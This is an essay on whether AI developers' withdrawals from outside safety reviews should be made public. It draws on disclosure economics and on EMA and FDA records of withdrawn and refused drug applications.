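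Sellers may also share an interest in staying silent. According to Dranove and Jin, no cigarette maker wanted to disclose long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have cut demand for all cigarettes. AI developers whose safeguards all fail in similar ways could be in the same position, although OpenAI did publish AISI's jailbreaks.

### Why silence is usually ambiguous

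The most important assumption for withdrawal is that outsiders know a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea.

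Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a given developer's model has been tested. A tested developer publishes if its score is higher than the score outsiders expect from a model with no published result. That expected score is about 41, a weighted average of 50 for untested models and about 21 for tested models that scored below 41. Every tested developer with a score under 41 therefore keeps quiet. If outsiders are 90% sure that a test took place, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. Registration at submission, which records that a review has begun before anyone knows its result, would therefore achieve much of what publishing the result would, provided that customers consult the register and draw the right conclusion.

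Developers with bad results gain here at the expense of developers whose models were never tested. The untested models are worth 50 on average, but outsiders value them at 41 because outsiders can't distinguish them from models that failed. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that if buyers reason correctly, sellers as a whole gain nothing from being free to hide results.

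DeMarzo and colleagues also assume that the seller chooses a test in secret and that any test can end without a usable result. A seller who fails can then claim the test was inconclusive. In AI evaluation, outsiders can't dismiss that claim because it is often true. METR, for example, declined to treat its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Under the model's assumptions, sellers tend to pick simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass, and a regulator can improve matters by setting a minimum standard. How much AI developers select among their own private tests is a separate, largely factual question.

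A developer can also misreport when testing started. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a fund manager with poor early returns pretends to have a shorter trading record, and investors can't challenge this because they don't know when the record began. An AI developer whose first three checkpoints failed could similarly report the evaluation as starting with the fourth.

Outsiders sometimes find out later that a company withheld information. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which investors learn bad news independently, and managers respond with information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. The managers thereby reveal that they had the information earlier. If researchers broke Heron's safeguards after launch and the company promptly produced an old test showing that the damage was limited, customers could ask why the company had not disclosed the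 test earlier.

Developers may also stay silent because disclosure itself can harm them. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents this as the standard alternative to Dye's explanation and credits it to Robert Verrecchia (1983). Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points on the same scale of 0 to 100, and everyone knows that the developer has a score. Developers below 20 then stay silent. A developer with a 15 would end up with 5 by publishing, and does better by accepting the silent group's average of 10. AI developers do face this kind of harm, since a detailed report may teach attackers a jailbreak or show competitors how the company trains its models. But stating that a review began in March and ended early in April reveals almost none of that, so the need for secrecy is a fair reason to redact a report but a poor one to hide that the review took place.

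Finally, customers may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory game between people who held information (senders) and people who had to guess it (receivers). According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, senders published favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and how much they withheld was closely related to what they believed about the receivers. Receivers judged silence too generously. A large business buying access to an AI model may judge it more accurately, because it has more time and more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, but an ordinary user probably won't.

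### What a withdrawal would reveal

This example combines these effects, using invented numbers. Developers submit 100 models for review, of which 20 are hazardous, meaning they have a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Early tests flag 16 of the 20 hazardous models and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 safe ones. Developers withdraw every flagged model, plus 5% of the unflagged ones for innocent reasons such as cost. Another 400 models never enter review, and 20% of those are hazardous. The fractions in the table are averages.

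| Group | Hazardous | Safe | Total | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Flagged and withdrawn | 16 | 8 | 24 | 67% |
| Not flagged but withdrawn | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5% |
| All withdrawn models | 16.2 | 11.6 | 27.8 | 58% |
| Stayed for the full review | 3.8 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 5% |
| Never submitted | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| Withdrawn and never submitted, combined | 96.2 | 331.6 | 427.8 | 22% |

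If withdrawals are public, a customer who sees one should put the chance that the model is hazardous at 58%, compared with 5% for a model that stays for the full review, even before anyone reads the report. If withdrawals are secret and developers release the withdrawn models anyway, the customer can't tell a withdrawn model from one that was never in review. The customer should then put the chance of hazard at 22% for any model without a report, barely above the 20% for a model nobody has tested. Yet an early test had already found the problem in about one in six of the hazardous models without a report.

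The 22% depends heavily on how many models skip review. If only 20 models had never been submitted, the figure would be 42%. The second case may better describe the three large developers that already give AISI their core models. A missing report on one of their flagship models should worry customers more than a missing report on a small company's model. Such a gap becomes weaker evidence each time one of these developers releases a model without submitting it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

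The 58% also depends heavily on how often developers withdraw for innocent reasons. If they withdrew 30% of the unflagged models instead of 5%, only 37% of withdrawn models would be hazardous. Even with the original numbers, 11.6 of the 27.8 withdrawn models are safe, so treating withdrawal as a sign of hazard would penalize developers who withdrew because of a false alarm or a budget cut. Letting developers state their reasons when withdrawals are published would help, although a developer with something to hide would give an innocent one.

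The example assumes that every flagged model is withdrawn, but that would change if withdrawals were public. If a full review always reaches the right answer, a developer with a flagged model has a one-in-three chance of a favourable report. With the payoffs for Heron, the developer does better to withdraw if that chance is below 62.5% when withdrawals are secret, or below 25% when they are public. Making withdrawals public would therefore persuade the developer to stay. But if every developer with a flagged model stayed, except for the 5% with innocent reasons to leave, withdrawn models would be no worse than submitted models in general. Customers would stop being suspicious of withdrawals, and developers with flagged models would again do better to withdraw.

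Developers are likely to withdraw some flagged models but not all. If the loss from suspicion rises linearly, from 0 when 20% of withdrawn models are hazardous to 30 when 58% are, developers settle at withdrawing about 42% of flagged models, and roughly half of all withdrawn models are hazardous. In this example, publicity cuts withdrawals of flagged models by more than half but doesn't end them.

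### Whether disclosure rules discourage testing

The argument so far assumes that the number of models entering review is fixed, but a developer who knows it can't leave quietly may prefer not to enter. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984 discussion paper, published as a journal article in 1985) is the classic analysis of this danger, for a seller who can choose whether to learn the quality of its own product. Dranove and Jin summarise the result: if learning is costly, a duty to disclose may lead sellers to learn less. They give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

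Stricter disclosure rules drive away the developers who most doubt their models, and those are the models a reviewer would most like to see. Heron's payoffs illustrate this. Suppose the early finding predicts the final report perfectly, and the developer can get a payoff of 80 by launching without ever entering review. If it can withdraw in secret, a bad finding still leaves it with 70, so it does better by submitting whenever the chance of a good finding is above 33%. If withdrawals are public, a bad finding leaves it with 40, and the chance must be above 67%. If the reviewer publishes every finding, a bad one leaves it with 20, and the chance must be above 75%.

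Launching without a review is worth less if customers come to expect one. If it is worth only 60, and a visible withdrawal still leaves the developer with 40, the developer submits whenever its chance of a good finding is above 33%, the same threshold as under secret withdrawal. A disclosure rule is therefore much less likely to deter developers from submitting when skipping review would itself substantially reduce the value of a launch.

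Economists disagree about whether less testing would be a loss. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2012) first considers firms that aren't liable for the harm their products cause. Consumers are better off if these firms must disclose what they already know about risks. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Liable firms have a separate reason to look for risks, so the argument for voluntary disclosure is somewhat weaker where developers are liable for harm.

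Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers spend too much on acquiring information when they are allowed to stay silent, partly because they can use good news and withhold bad news. He concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. His argument assumes that buyer and seller start out equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome when the seller knows more from the beginning. AI developers usually do know more, because they have run their own tests before an institute sees the model.

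The implications of the warning about reduced testing for AI also depend on which tests would disappear. A developer has to test Heron to sell it, and California requires reports on risk assessments when the model launches, so a rule about outside reviews is unlikely to leave the company ignorant of its own model. But the company might rely on in-house tests instead, in which case officials would learn less while the company learned about as much as before.

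Publishing less detail can keep more developers in review. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies certifiers that measure quality precisely but publish only a broad grade such as "pass". Makers of middling products are then more willing to apply, and the public can be better informed than if the certifier published exact scores. Broad grades suit AI fairly well because they also give attackers less information. But a single pass mark can hide a serious weakness in one domain, so a reviewer would need to grade each domain separately.

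### What happens when reviewers publish rejections

Farhi and colleagues study certifiers such as academic journals and credit rating agencies, most of which don't reveal whom they have rejected. In their theory, a product's quality is high, low or unacceptable, and the seller doesn't know which. A strict certifier approves only high-quality products, while a lenient one also approves low-quality ones. Sellers can apply to only one certifier at a time, and a second attempt causes delay. Buyers won't buy an uncertified product. Certifiers follow the disclosure policy they announce, though buyers sometimes hear about a rejection by chance.

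The certifiers hide rejections mainly because sellers choose which certifier to use. A demanding certifier that published its rejections would lose applicants to one that didn't. Demanding certifiers wouldn't agree to all publish their rejections either, because together they would attract fewer applicants.

Compulsory publication has a surprising effect, which is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 40% of acceptable products are of high quality and worth 100, the rest are worth 50, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A second attempt at certification costs 10% of the price. If every seller goes straight to the easier certifier, each gets 70. When rejections are secret, a single seller can do better by trying the demanding certifier first. That seller has a 40% chance of getting 100 and otherwise gets 63 (70 less 10%), an average of about 78. But if all sellers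 do this, buyers realise that any product with the easier certificate must have failed the harder test, and they pay only 50 for it, which leaves the seller 45. Sellers then average 67, less than the 70 they would get if they all went straight to the easier certifier.

Publishing rejections ends this pattern. A seller who fails the demanding test now gets the low price whatever the others do, so all sellers go straight to the easier certifier and get 70 each. Farhi and colleagues prove that, in their model, compulsory transparency never makes sellers worse off and sometimes makes them better off. Buyers may be worse off because they no longer find out which products are high quality. Farhi and colleagues add that the case for transparency would be stronger if buyers were naive.

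The explanation of why certifiers keep quiet fits AI review well. AISI and METR don't compete for fees as rating agencies do, but they can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so they have a similar reason to accept confidentiality. The prediction that publishing rejections sends applicants to easier reviewers is also plausible for AI. The conclusions about who gains are much less useful, because the theory assumes that an uncertified product earns nothing, whereas Heron can be sold without a certificate. The theory also counts only the welfare of buyers and sellers, so it leaves out the harm to a hospital that never bought Heron but is attacked by someone who did.

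### When applicants give up

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines an applicant's decision to abandon a review, with drug approval as the main application. The applicant pays for research that gradually shows whether a product is good, and the results are public as they arrive. The evaluator approves the product once the evidence is strong enough, and the applicant then gets a fixed benefit, even if the product is bad. If the applicant gives up, it gets nothing.

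The applicant continues research while the evidence is moderately encouraging and stops once the evidence is bad enough that more research isn't worth its cost. A stricter evaluator makes the applicant stop sooner, because approval requires more favorable evidence. When research is costly, applicants always stop too early from society's point of view, since they ignore what the evaluator would gain from knowing more.

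Henry and Ottaviani compare ways of dividing power between the evaluator and the applicant. If the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, it sets the highest standard and the applicant gives up soonest. If the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, it chooses a more lenient one, the applicant does more research, and neither side is worse off. AISI's escalating tiers of tests look more like the open-ended arrangement. AISI also drafts headline statements in advance, which is a kind of commitment, but a developer can't rely on statements it hasn't seen.

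Their most striking result is that when research is costly or delay is damaging, society may do better if the applicant has more control and the evaluator can only accept or refuse the evidence it is offered. This supports lighter regulation, but it applies poorly to AI. In their theory, an applicant who gives up never sells the product, so a strict standard risks keeping good drugs off the market. Heron's developer can give up and still launch, so the public loses the evidence instead. The value of launching anyway also gives the developer a reason to stop much sooner than a drug company would, even if the institute does most of the testing at its own expense.

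AI reviews also differ because the results are private. Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions would still hold if only the applicant saw the results, provided that it could prove the ones it disclosed and the evaluator could observe how long the research had lasted. A customer reading about Heron's clean result doesn't know how long the testing lasted. Two weeks of testing that went well would look the same as four months of testing with the first three and a half left out, unless someone had recorded when the review began.

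## What do withdrawn drug applications in Europe show?

A company that wants to sell a new cancer, diabetes or antiviral medicine in the European Union has to apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Every month EMA publishes a list of the new medicines it is evaluating, with the active substance and disease area of each. If a company withdraws its application, EMA publishes the company's letter explaining why and usually an assessment of the medicine. Europe therefore has a long public record of how companies behave when a review goes badly and they know they can't withdraw in secret.

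Drug companies need a licence to sell, so they have less to gain from withdrawing than Heron's developer does. The European figures are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to bad news than of how often AI developers would withdraw.

### What the applicant knows at each stage

EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) has 210 days to judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, not counting pauses while the company prepares its answers. Around day 80 the company receives the reviewers' preliminary reports. By day 120 the committee sends a list of questions, including any "major objections", which rule out approval unless the company resolves them. The clock then stops, normally for about 90 days. Reviewers assess the company's answers, and by day 180 the committee lists the remaining issues. After a second pause of about 30 days, the committee gives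 its opinion by day 210. The European Commission then makes the binding decision.

In *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026) calculate that the whole procedure should take about 349 days, including 19 days of initial checks. It often takes much longer, mainly because companies ask for longer pauses. The 16 refused applications in their study took 523 days on average.

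Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, explain that only the applicant can withdraw an application, and can do so at any time before the Commission decides. A company can therefore read a negative opinion and withdraw before it becomes a formal refusal. It can also ask for a re-examination within 15 days of receiving the opinion. It then has 60 days to set out its grounds, and the committee has another 60 to consider them. The company can still withdraw during that period.

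Many applicants get past the first list of questions. Hitsch and Seifert cite Amaouche and colleagues' study of 64 applications from small and medium-sized companies between 2011 and 2015. The committee raised major objections about whether the medicine works in 51 of them, yet it recommended 42 of the 64 for approval. At least 29 of the 51 must therefore have overcome the objection. By day 180 a company knows much more, because it has answered the objections once and can see which answers failed, and a negative opinion removes most of the remaining doubt.

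Pennings and colleagues studied when companies withdraw, using full applications for new medicines that failed between 2021 and 2025. They excluded generics and other applications that rely on existing evidence. Companies withdrew 31 of the applications before an opinion, and the committee gave a negative opinion on the other 16. One company withdrew after 62 days, before it had received the first questions, and press releases cited commercial reasons after a takeover. Nine withdrew without answering the first questions, and one withdrew after answering them. Ten more withdrew without answering the outstanding issues, and the last ten withdrew after answering those too. So 30 of the 31 had seen the committee's first questions, and 20 stayed past day 180. The ten that stayed longest spent an average of 536 days in the procedure, and one spent 947.

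Most of these companies seem to have waited until their chances of approval were poor, which fits the theory. In the earlier example of a licensing system, a company did better to withdraw only when its chance of approval fell below about 9%. But the sample contains only failed applications, so we can't use it to learn how many companies faced similar objections, stayed in the process and won approval.

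The nine that withdrew straight after the first questions often had problems they could hardly have solved in 90 days. Four hadn't shown that their manufacturing process worked reliably. Five had trouble with the wording of the use they wanted approved, and companies with this problem had often sought approval for a wider group of patients than they had studied. A company can usually fix the wording by requesting a narrower use, but the narrower approval may be worth too little to justify continuing.

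### How many withdrawals follow an unfavourable view

Hitsch and Seifert examined all 330 withdrawals that EMA published for January 2006 to December 2024. In 288 cases (87.3%), the committee wasn't convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks and did not support approval. In 25 cases, it hadn't finished its review. In 16, the company withdrew its application despite a positive opinion, mostly for strategic or economic reasons.

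The 87.3% figure shows that a withdrawal in this system is strong evidence of an unfavourable early finding. It is not the share of withdrawn medicines that deserved refusal, because it includes provisional views, and some of those companies might have overcome the objections if they had stayed in the review, as many of the small companies did.

In 237 letters (71.8%), companies gave EMA's evaluation as the reason for withdrawing, and in another ten they cited an evaluation that they expected but EMA had not yet published. They cited marketing strategy in 49 letters. The maker of Rayoqta, a treatment for a form of sight loss, wrote that it couldn't resolve EMA's concerns in the time available, according to the NHS's *Rayoqta (abicipar pegol)*. Bad news can also come from the company's own research. The maker of Puldysa, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, withdrew after a main study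 stopped because it couldn't achieve its objectives, according to the NHS's *Withdrawal of the marketing authorisation application*.

The companies' letters are less complete than EMA's own account. Companies cited an actual or expected evaluation in at most 247 of them, so in at least 41 of the 288 cases with an unfavourable view, the company gave another reason or none. Some of those reasons may be true, since a company can doubt both its chances of approval and its market. Readers can notice the mismatch only because EMA publishes its own view alongside the company's letter.

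The withdrawals most like those in AI are the 86 for medicines already on sale. The companies had asked to extend or change an existing approval, for example to cover a new disease. When they withdrew, they gave up the new claim but kept selling the product, much as an AI developer might drop a capability claim from a review and still release the model. The committee had an unfavourable view in 58 of these 86 cases (67%), compared with 230 of the 244 withdrawn first-time applications (94%). A withdrawal was weaker evidence of a bad finding when the product was already on the market, perhaps because the company had less to lose by changing its plans.

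None of these figures is a withdrawal rate. Hitsch and Seifert compare the 330 withdrawals with 1,215 authorisations, which makes withdrawals 21.4% of the combined total. That percentage overstates the withdrawal rate for new applications for three reasons. They count only authorisations that were still active in April 2026, so they miss medicines that EMA recommended during the period and companies later took off the market. The total omits refusals. And the 330 withdrawals include the 86 requests to change existing approvals, while the 1,215 authorisations are a count of medicines, not of successful requests. Removing the 86 requests lowers the figure to about 17%, and the true rate must be lower still because of the other two problems.

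Smaller samples suggest that companies have withdrawn around one in ten applications in recent years. EMA's *Human medicines highlights 2017* (2018) lists 92 positive opinions, 6 negative opinions and 14 withdrawals, so 12.5% of that year's outcomes were withdrawals. Hitsch and Seifert also cite Byrne and colleagues' analysis of 142 applications from 2016 to 2018, of which companies had withdrawn 11, or about 8%. That sample was drawn from applications whose trial reports EMA had published, so it may not be typical.

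### Why a company would withdraw when refusal looks likely

A company can't sell a new medicine after either a refusal or a withdrawal, so avoiding the refusal must bring some other benefit. Pennings and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises drug companies on applications, propose several hypotheses about what that benefit is. Their evidence is the public assessment documents, which rarely record executives' reasoning.

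One reason to withdraw is to protect the company's reputation. A negative opinion is public and may worry investors and affect the company's later applications or its dealings with other regulators. A company that withdraws can give its own explanation, such as a change of priorities.

Companies may also withdraw so they can repair the application and submit it again. The committee had major objections about manufacturing or quality in 15 of the 31 withdrawn applications, but such problems contributed to only 4 of the 16 refusals. Fixing them may require new production work, a fresh inspection or months of data on how the medicine keeps in storage, and it can make sense to do that outside the procedure. A refused company can also reapply, but with a refusal on its record.

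The higher rate of manufacturing problems doesn't prove that withdrawn medicines were worse than refused ones. Pennings and colleagues point out that companies that stayed to the end had more time to settle objections, and the committee didn't list settled objections among its reasons for refusal. Companies that withdrew early never answered such objections. The published report on a withdrawn application may therefore make a product look worse than a completed review would have.

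Companies may also withdraw because EMA publishes a full report after a refusal but a less extensive one after a withdrawal. If a company withdraws during a re-examination, EMA still publishes the report on the original negative opinion but gives no details of the re-examination.

Re-examinations show that companies still have reasons to withdraw after a negative finding is public. Of the 16 companies with negative opinions, 12 asked for a re-examination. Five of those withdrew before it ended, and the other seven received a second negative opinion. The five could not have been hiding the first opinion, because EMA announces it within days. They could still avoid a second negative opinion and a formal refusal by the Commission. Some may have decided that further argument was a waste of money.

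Pennings and colleagues also suggest why some companies continue with an application when they have little hope of approval. A company racing to be first on the market may accept a high risk of refusal, and an inexperienced one may misread the committee's questions. Small companies may have spent most of their money on one medicine and have no alternative. A company may even stay in the process to influence the wording of the final report.

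### What EMA publishes after a withdrawal

Under Article 11 of EU Regulation 726/2004, a company that withdraws a drug application before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives its opinion must tell the agency why. EMA must publish the reasons and any available assessment report, after removing commercially confidential information. It began publishing these records in January 2006, and it also publishes information about applications withdrawn after an opinion.

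EMA normally publishes the withdrawal letter and a plain-language Q&A on the Friday after the committee's next monthly meeting. The assessment report follows within three months. According to EMA's *What we publish on medicines and when*, the company's own clinical trial reports are due within 150 days of the letter. In one recent case, on 24 June 2026, Sanofi withdrew an application to extend the approval of its drug Dupixent, and EMA first published the entry on 23 July. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* notes that when the US drug regulator refuses to accept an application for review, it doesn't disclose the refusal letter at the time it sends it.

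The monthly list of medicines under evaluation works roughly like a register of clinical trials, but for reviews. Together, the list and these documents tell the public that there was a review, when the company withdrew, what reason it gave and what the reviewers thought. This answers most of the questions that Heron's withdrawal would leave open.

A company can still avoid a public assessment report by withdrawing early. EMA publishes the last assessment report that the committee adopted, and before day 120 there isn't one. A company could read the reviewers' preliminary reports at day 80 and leave before the committee met, though EMA would still publish the letter and the questions and answers. There is little sign that companies exploit this. Only one of the 31 in the 2021–2025 sample left so early, and its reasons appear to have been commercial. But the ten companies that cited an evaluation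 EMA hadn't yet published show that some do leave because they expect bad news.

Pennings and colleagues found no public assessment report for three of the 31 withdrawals, including that early one, and no detailed report for two of the 16 refusals. Reports were missing at about the same rate for both, so it is unlikely that companies were escaping scrutiny by withdrawing. Redaction is harder to assess from outside. Pennings and colleagues warn that the public reports are edited versions of the committee's deliberations and may omit some factors behind its view. Reports on withdrawals also leave out how long the review clock was stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much of a long review was due to the company.

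Most European applications never go through EMA's central review, which is a larger gap. Companies can instead use the decentralised procedure, in which one national regulator leads the assessment on behalf of several countries. *Licensing failure in the European decentralised procedure* (2015) covers 492 procedures that the Dutch regulator led and completed between 2008 and 2012. Of these, 48 failed, including 40 that companies had withdrawn. Hitsch and Seifert note that EMA's published withdrawals don't include these failures.

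National rules can be much weaker. Germany is finishing a long transition in which makers of allergy treatments must obtain full approval for products that previously didn't need it. When the regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, rejects a product, it publishes its reasons, but according to *Therapy Allergen Ordinance (TAO)*, it publishes only the date if the company withdraws first. A company that expects a rejection can therefore keep the objections off the regulator's website by withdrawing before the decision. The public would still learn that a withdrawal took place, which is more than it would learn about Heron, but it couldn't tell from the date alone whether the product was dangerous or unprofitable.

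People can ask EMA for documents it doesn't publish, but requests have been a poor substitute for a duty to publish. The French drug bulletin Prescrire made five complaints about the agency to the European Ombudsman in August 2010, after EMA refused several of its requests. In two of those cases, EMA said it had refused because a review was still in progress. Article 11 avoids this difficulty for withdrawn applications by requiring EMA to publish without a request.

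The EU has just replaced its medicines law. Most of the new provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Until then, companies withdraw applications under the existing system.

### Whether publication changed what companies do

The best test would compare how often companies withdrew at each stage before and after January 2006. Neither of the 2026 studies does this. The agency reported on withdrawn applications as a group in the 1990s, in one report covering 1995 to 1998 and another on outcomes up to July 1999, so withdrawals were never completely hidden. But the available counts come from different periods and kinds of application.

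| Applications | Withdrawn | Refused or negative opinion | Withdrawals as a share of failures | Withdrawals as a share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA reviews begun in 1997–2000 | 29 | 3 | 91% | 26% |
| Decentralised procedures led by the Netherlands, 2008–2012 | 40 | 8 | 83% | 8% |
| EMA outcomes in 2017 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 12.5% |
| EMA, full applications for new medicines, 2021–2025 | 31 | 16 | 66% | Not known |

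*Main Reasons for Registration Application Refusal*, a paper on Brazil's drug regulator, reports the 1997–2000 figures from a study by Pignatti and colleagues. In those years, nearly all companies whose applications failed had withdrawn them. In the later EMA samples, about a third of failures ended in a negative opinion, as one would expect if publication had made withdrawing quietly less attractive. The decentralised figures also fit this explanation, since companies outside EMA's publication system still withdrew in more than four out of five failures.

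The evidence is too weak to show that publication was the cause. The EMA rows cover different mixes of medicines, and one covers a single year. EMA took on more kinds of medicine over the period, and its scientific standards and advice to applicants also changed. The decentralised procedure handles many generics, which tend to fail for different reasons from new medicines. Counting the five companies that withdrew during re-examination would raise the 66% figure to 77%. The overall failure rate, which includes withdrawals and negative opinions, didn't fall steadily either. The Brazilian paper cites a rate of 40% for new medicines in 2009, three years after publication began, compared with 29% in Pignatti's sample.

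It is clearer that companies still withdraw applications when they know the public will find out. EMA published 330 withdrawals in 19 years, most with an unfavourable view attached. There is also no evidence that companies have stopped applying to avoid publicity, but a company that wants to sell a cancer drug across Europe has no other route. An AI developer can skip review altogether, so the European experience is weak evidence that disclosure would not drive developers away.

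Publication has at least let researchers learn why applications fail. *Disclosure of grounds of European withdrawn and refused applications* (Tafuri and colleagues, 2012) called it a step forward for transparency. According to Hitsch and Seifert, that study covered 86 applications that companies withdrew or regulators refused between 2003 and 2010 and found 156 major objections, 106 of them about efficacy. Efficacy was also a common problem in the 31 withdrawals from 2021 to 2025, of which 23 had objections about study design and 20 about insufficient evidence that the medicine worked.

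Applicants have had nearly two decades of published failures to learn from, yet some still make the same mistakes. The reports may still have helped other companies, since one that learned from them and won approval wouldn't appear among the failures. But the repeated mistakes are a reason not to expect too much from a public record of failed AI reviews as a warning to other developers.

Older figures from the same agency, then called EMEA, suggest that companies withdraw more often when they lose less by it. A company with a medicine for a rare disease can apply for "orphan" status, which brings financial incentives. If it doesn't get the status, it can still develop the medicine and seek approval to sell it, so the review is closer to a voluntary AI evaluation than to a licence. From 2001 to 2003, companies withdrew 84 of 250 applications for orphan status, while the agency's committee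 gave a negative opinion on only five (EMEA, 2004). The figures don't include the companies' reasons, and some probably withdrew to gather more evidence and apply again. Even so, a third of applications ended in withdrawal, and anyone counting only the negative opinions would have thought that almost all of them succeeded.

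## What does the US Food and Drug Administration reveal about failed and withdrawn applications?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and food ingredients under different rules. A company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. If qualified experts generally recognise a new food ingredient as safe, a company can sell it without asking the FDA, and the company itself judges whether they do. The FDA has traditionally kept failed drug applications secret, but it publishes a list of the ingredient reviews that companies abandon. AI developers get the more lenient rule in both respects, because they can sell without approval, as food companies can, and leave a review in confidence, as drug companies usually could.

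### Confidential drug applications

Under section 314.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the main rule on drug applications, the FDA may not disclose that an application exists until it sends an approval letter, unless the application is already public knowledge. Even if the application is public knowledge, its data stay confidential until approval, although the commissioner can release a summary for a specific public discussion, such as a meeting of outside advisers.

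The rule allows more disclosure for abandoned applications. Once nobody is working, or will work, to get a drug approved, anyone can ask for its safety and effectiveness data, and the FDA should release them except in extraordinary circumstances. But people can only ask about an application they have heard of, and a company may be able to keep the data secret by saying that it still hopes for approval.

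A company can withdraw an application at any time before approval and apply again later. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal by the applicant of an unapproved application*, if the FDA has found deficiencies by then, it lists them in the letter acknowledging the withdrawal. The agency sends this list only to the company. A safety institute could send Heron's developer a similar letter with little effort, which would put the early finding in writing before anyone could dispute it.

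### Refuse-to-file letters

An application can fail in its first 60 days, while the FDA checks whether it is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency sends a refuse-to-file letter with its reasons. These letters are confidential, but FDA staff could read them. Their paper, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, covers 2,475 applications for new drugs or new uses of approved drugs from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused to file 98 of them (4%), in 103 letters containing 644 reasons. Most of the reasons were scientific, such as missing evidence on safety or manufacturing, and only 100 concerned organisation or legal formalities.

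Companies did not disclose 84.5% of the letters. They announced 16, none in full, and revealed 35 of the 644 reasons (5.4%). That share may be an overestimate, because the researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure.

Companies seem to have disclosed the letters mainly to inform investors. Those with shares traded in the United States announced 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies announced one of 35, and that one came from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important setbacks, but no comparable law required companies to tell patients.

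The FDA eventually published 29 of the letters with redactions, typically almost three years after sending them, and only for drugs it had since approved. Of the 98 applications, 60 had still not been approved by July 2019, and at most eight of the letters about these 60 were public. The public record therefore contained mostly refusals that companies later overcame.

After a refusal, companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications and formally withdrew only ten, six without resubmitting and four after resubmitting. Another 37 lay dormant, typically for about six years. A disclosure rule for AI that applied only when a developer announced its withdrawal would miss a developer that stopped responding to the reviewer. The rule would need a deadline after which a dormant review counts as withdrawn.

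### Refusal letters and press releases

If the FDA completes its review and won't approve a drug in its present form, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can fix them and resubmit. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, compared 61 of these letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. They split both into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

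Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and their press releases about another 13 matched nothing in the letters. They mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%. They disclosed requests for a new clinical trial more often, with a matching statement for 19 of the 32 letters that asked for one, perhaps because investors would soon have noticed the extra cost and delay. In seven letters the FDA reported higher mortality among patients who had received the drug, but only one company mentioned this in its press release.

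Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers specialising in FDA matters, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the study didn't show how many of the FDA's reasons were important enough to matter to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also suspected that the study was advocacy by an agency that had wanted to publish the letters for years. The first objection has some force, because the letters averaged about 11 statements each and a press release can fairly omit minor ones, though not one about higher mortality. The companies' official filings wouldn't have filled many of the gaps either. Of 33 letters that companies mentioned in both a press release and a filing, the filing gave more of the letter's content for only seven.

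When an AI developer's system card summarises an outside review, readers face the same problem unless the reviewer publishes its own account, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The 2025 change of policy

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing both kinds of letter when the agency sent them. Industry objected and the FDA didn't act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, had spoken in favour of publishing complete response letters but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 opinion column in Life Science Leader.

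The FDA began publishing its complete response letters in July 2025, starting with about 200 concerning drugs it had later approved. In September it released 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications, with the companies' names. It promised to publish new letters promptly and to release older ones about withdrawn or abandoned applications in batches, but on its database page, *Complete Response Letters*, it writes only that it "may" add letters from its archives.

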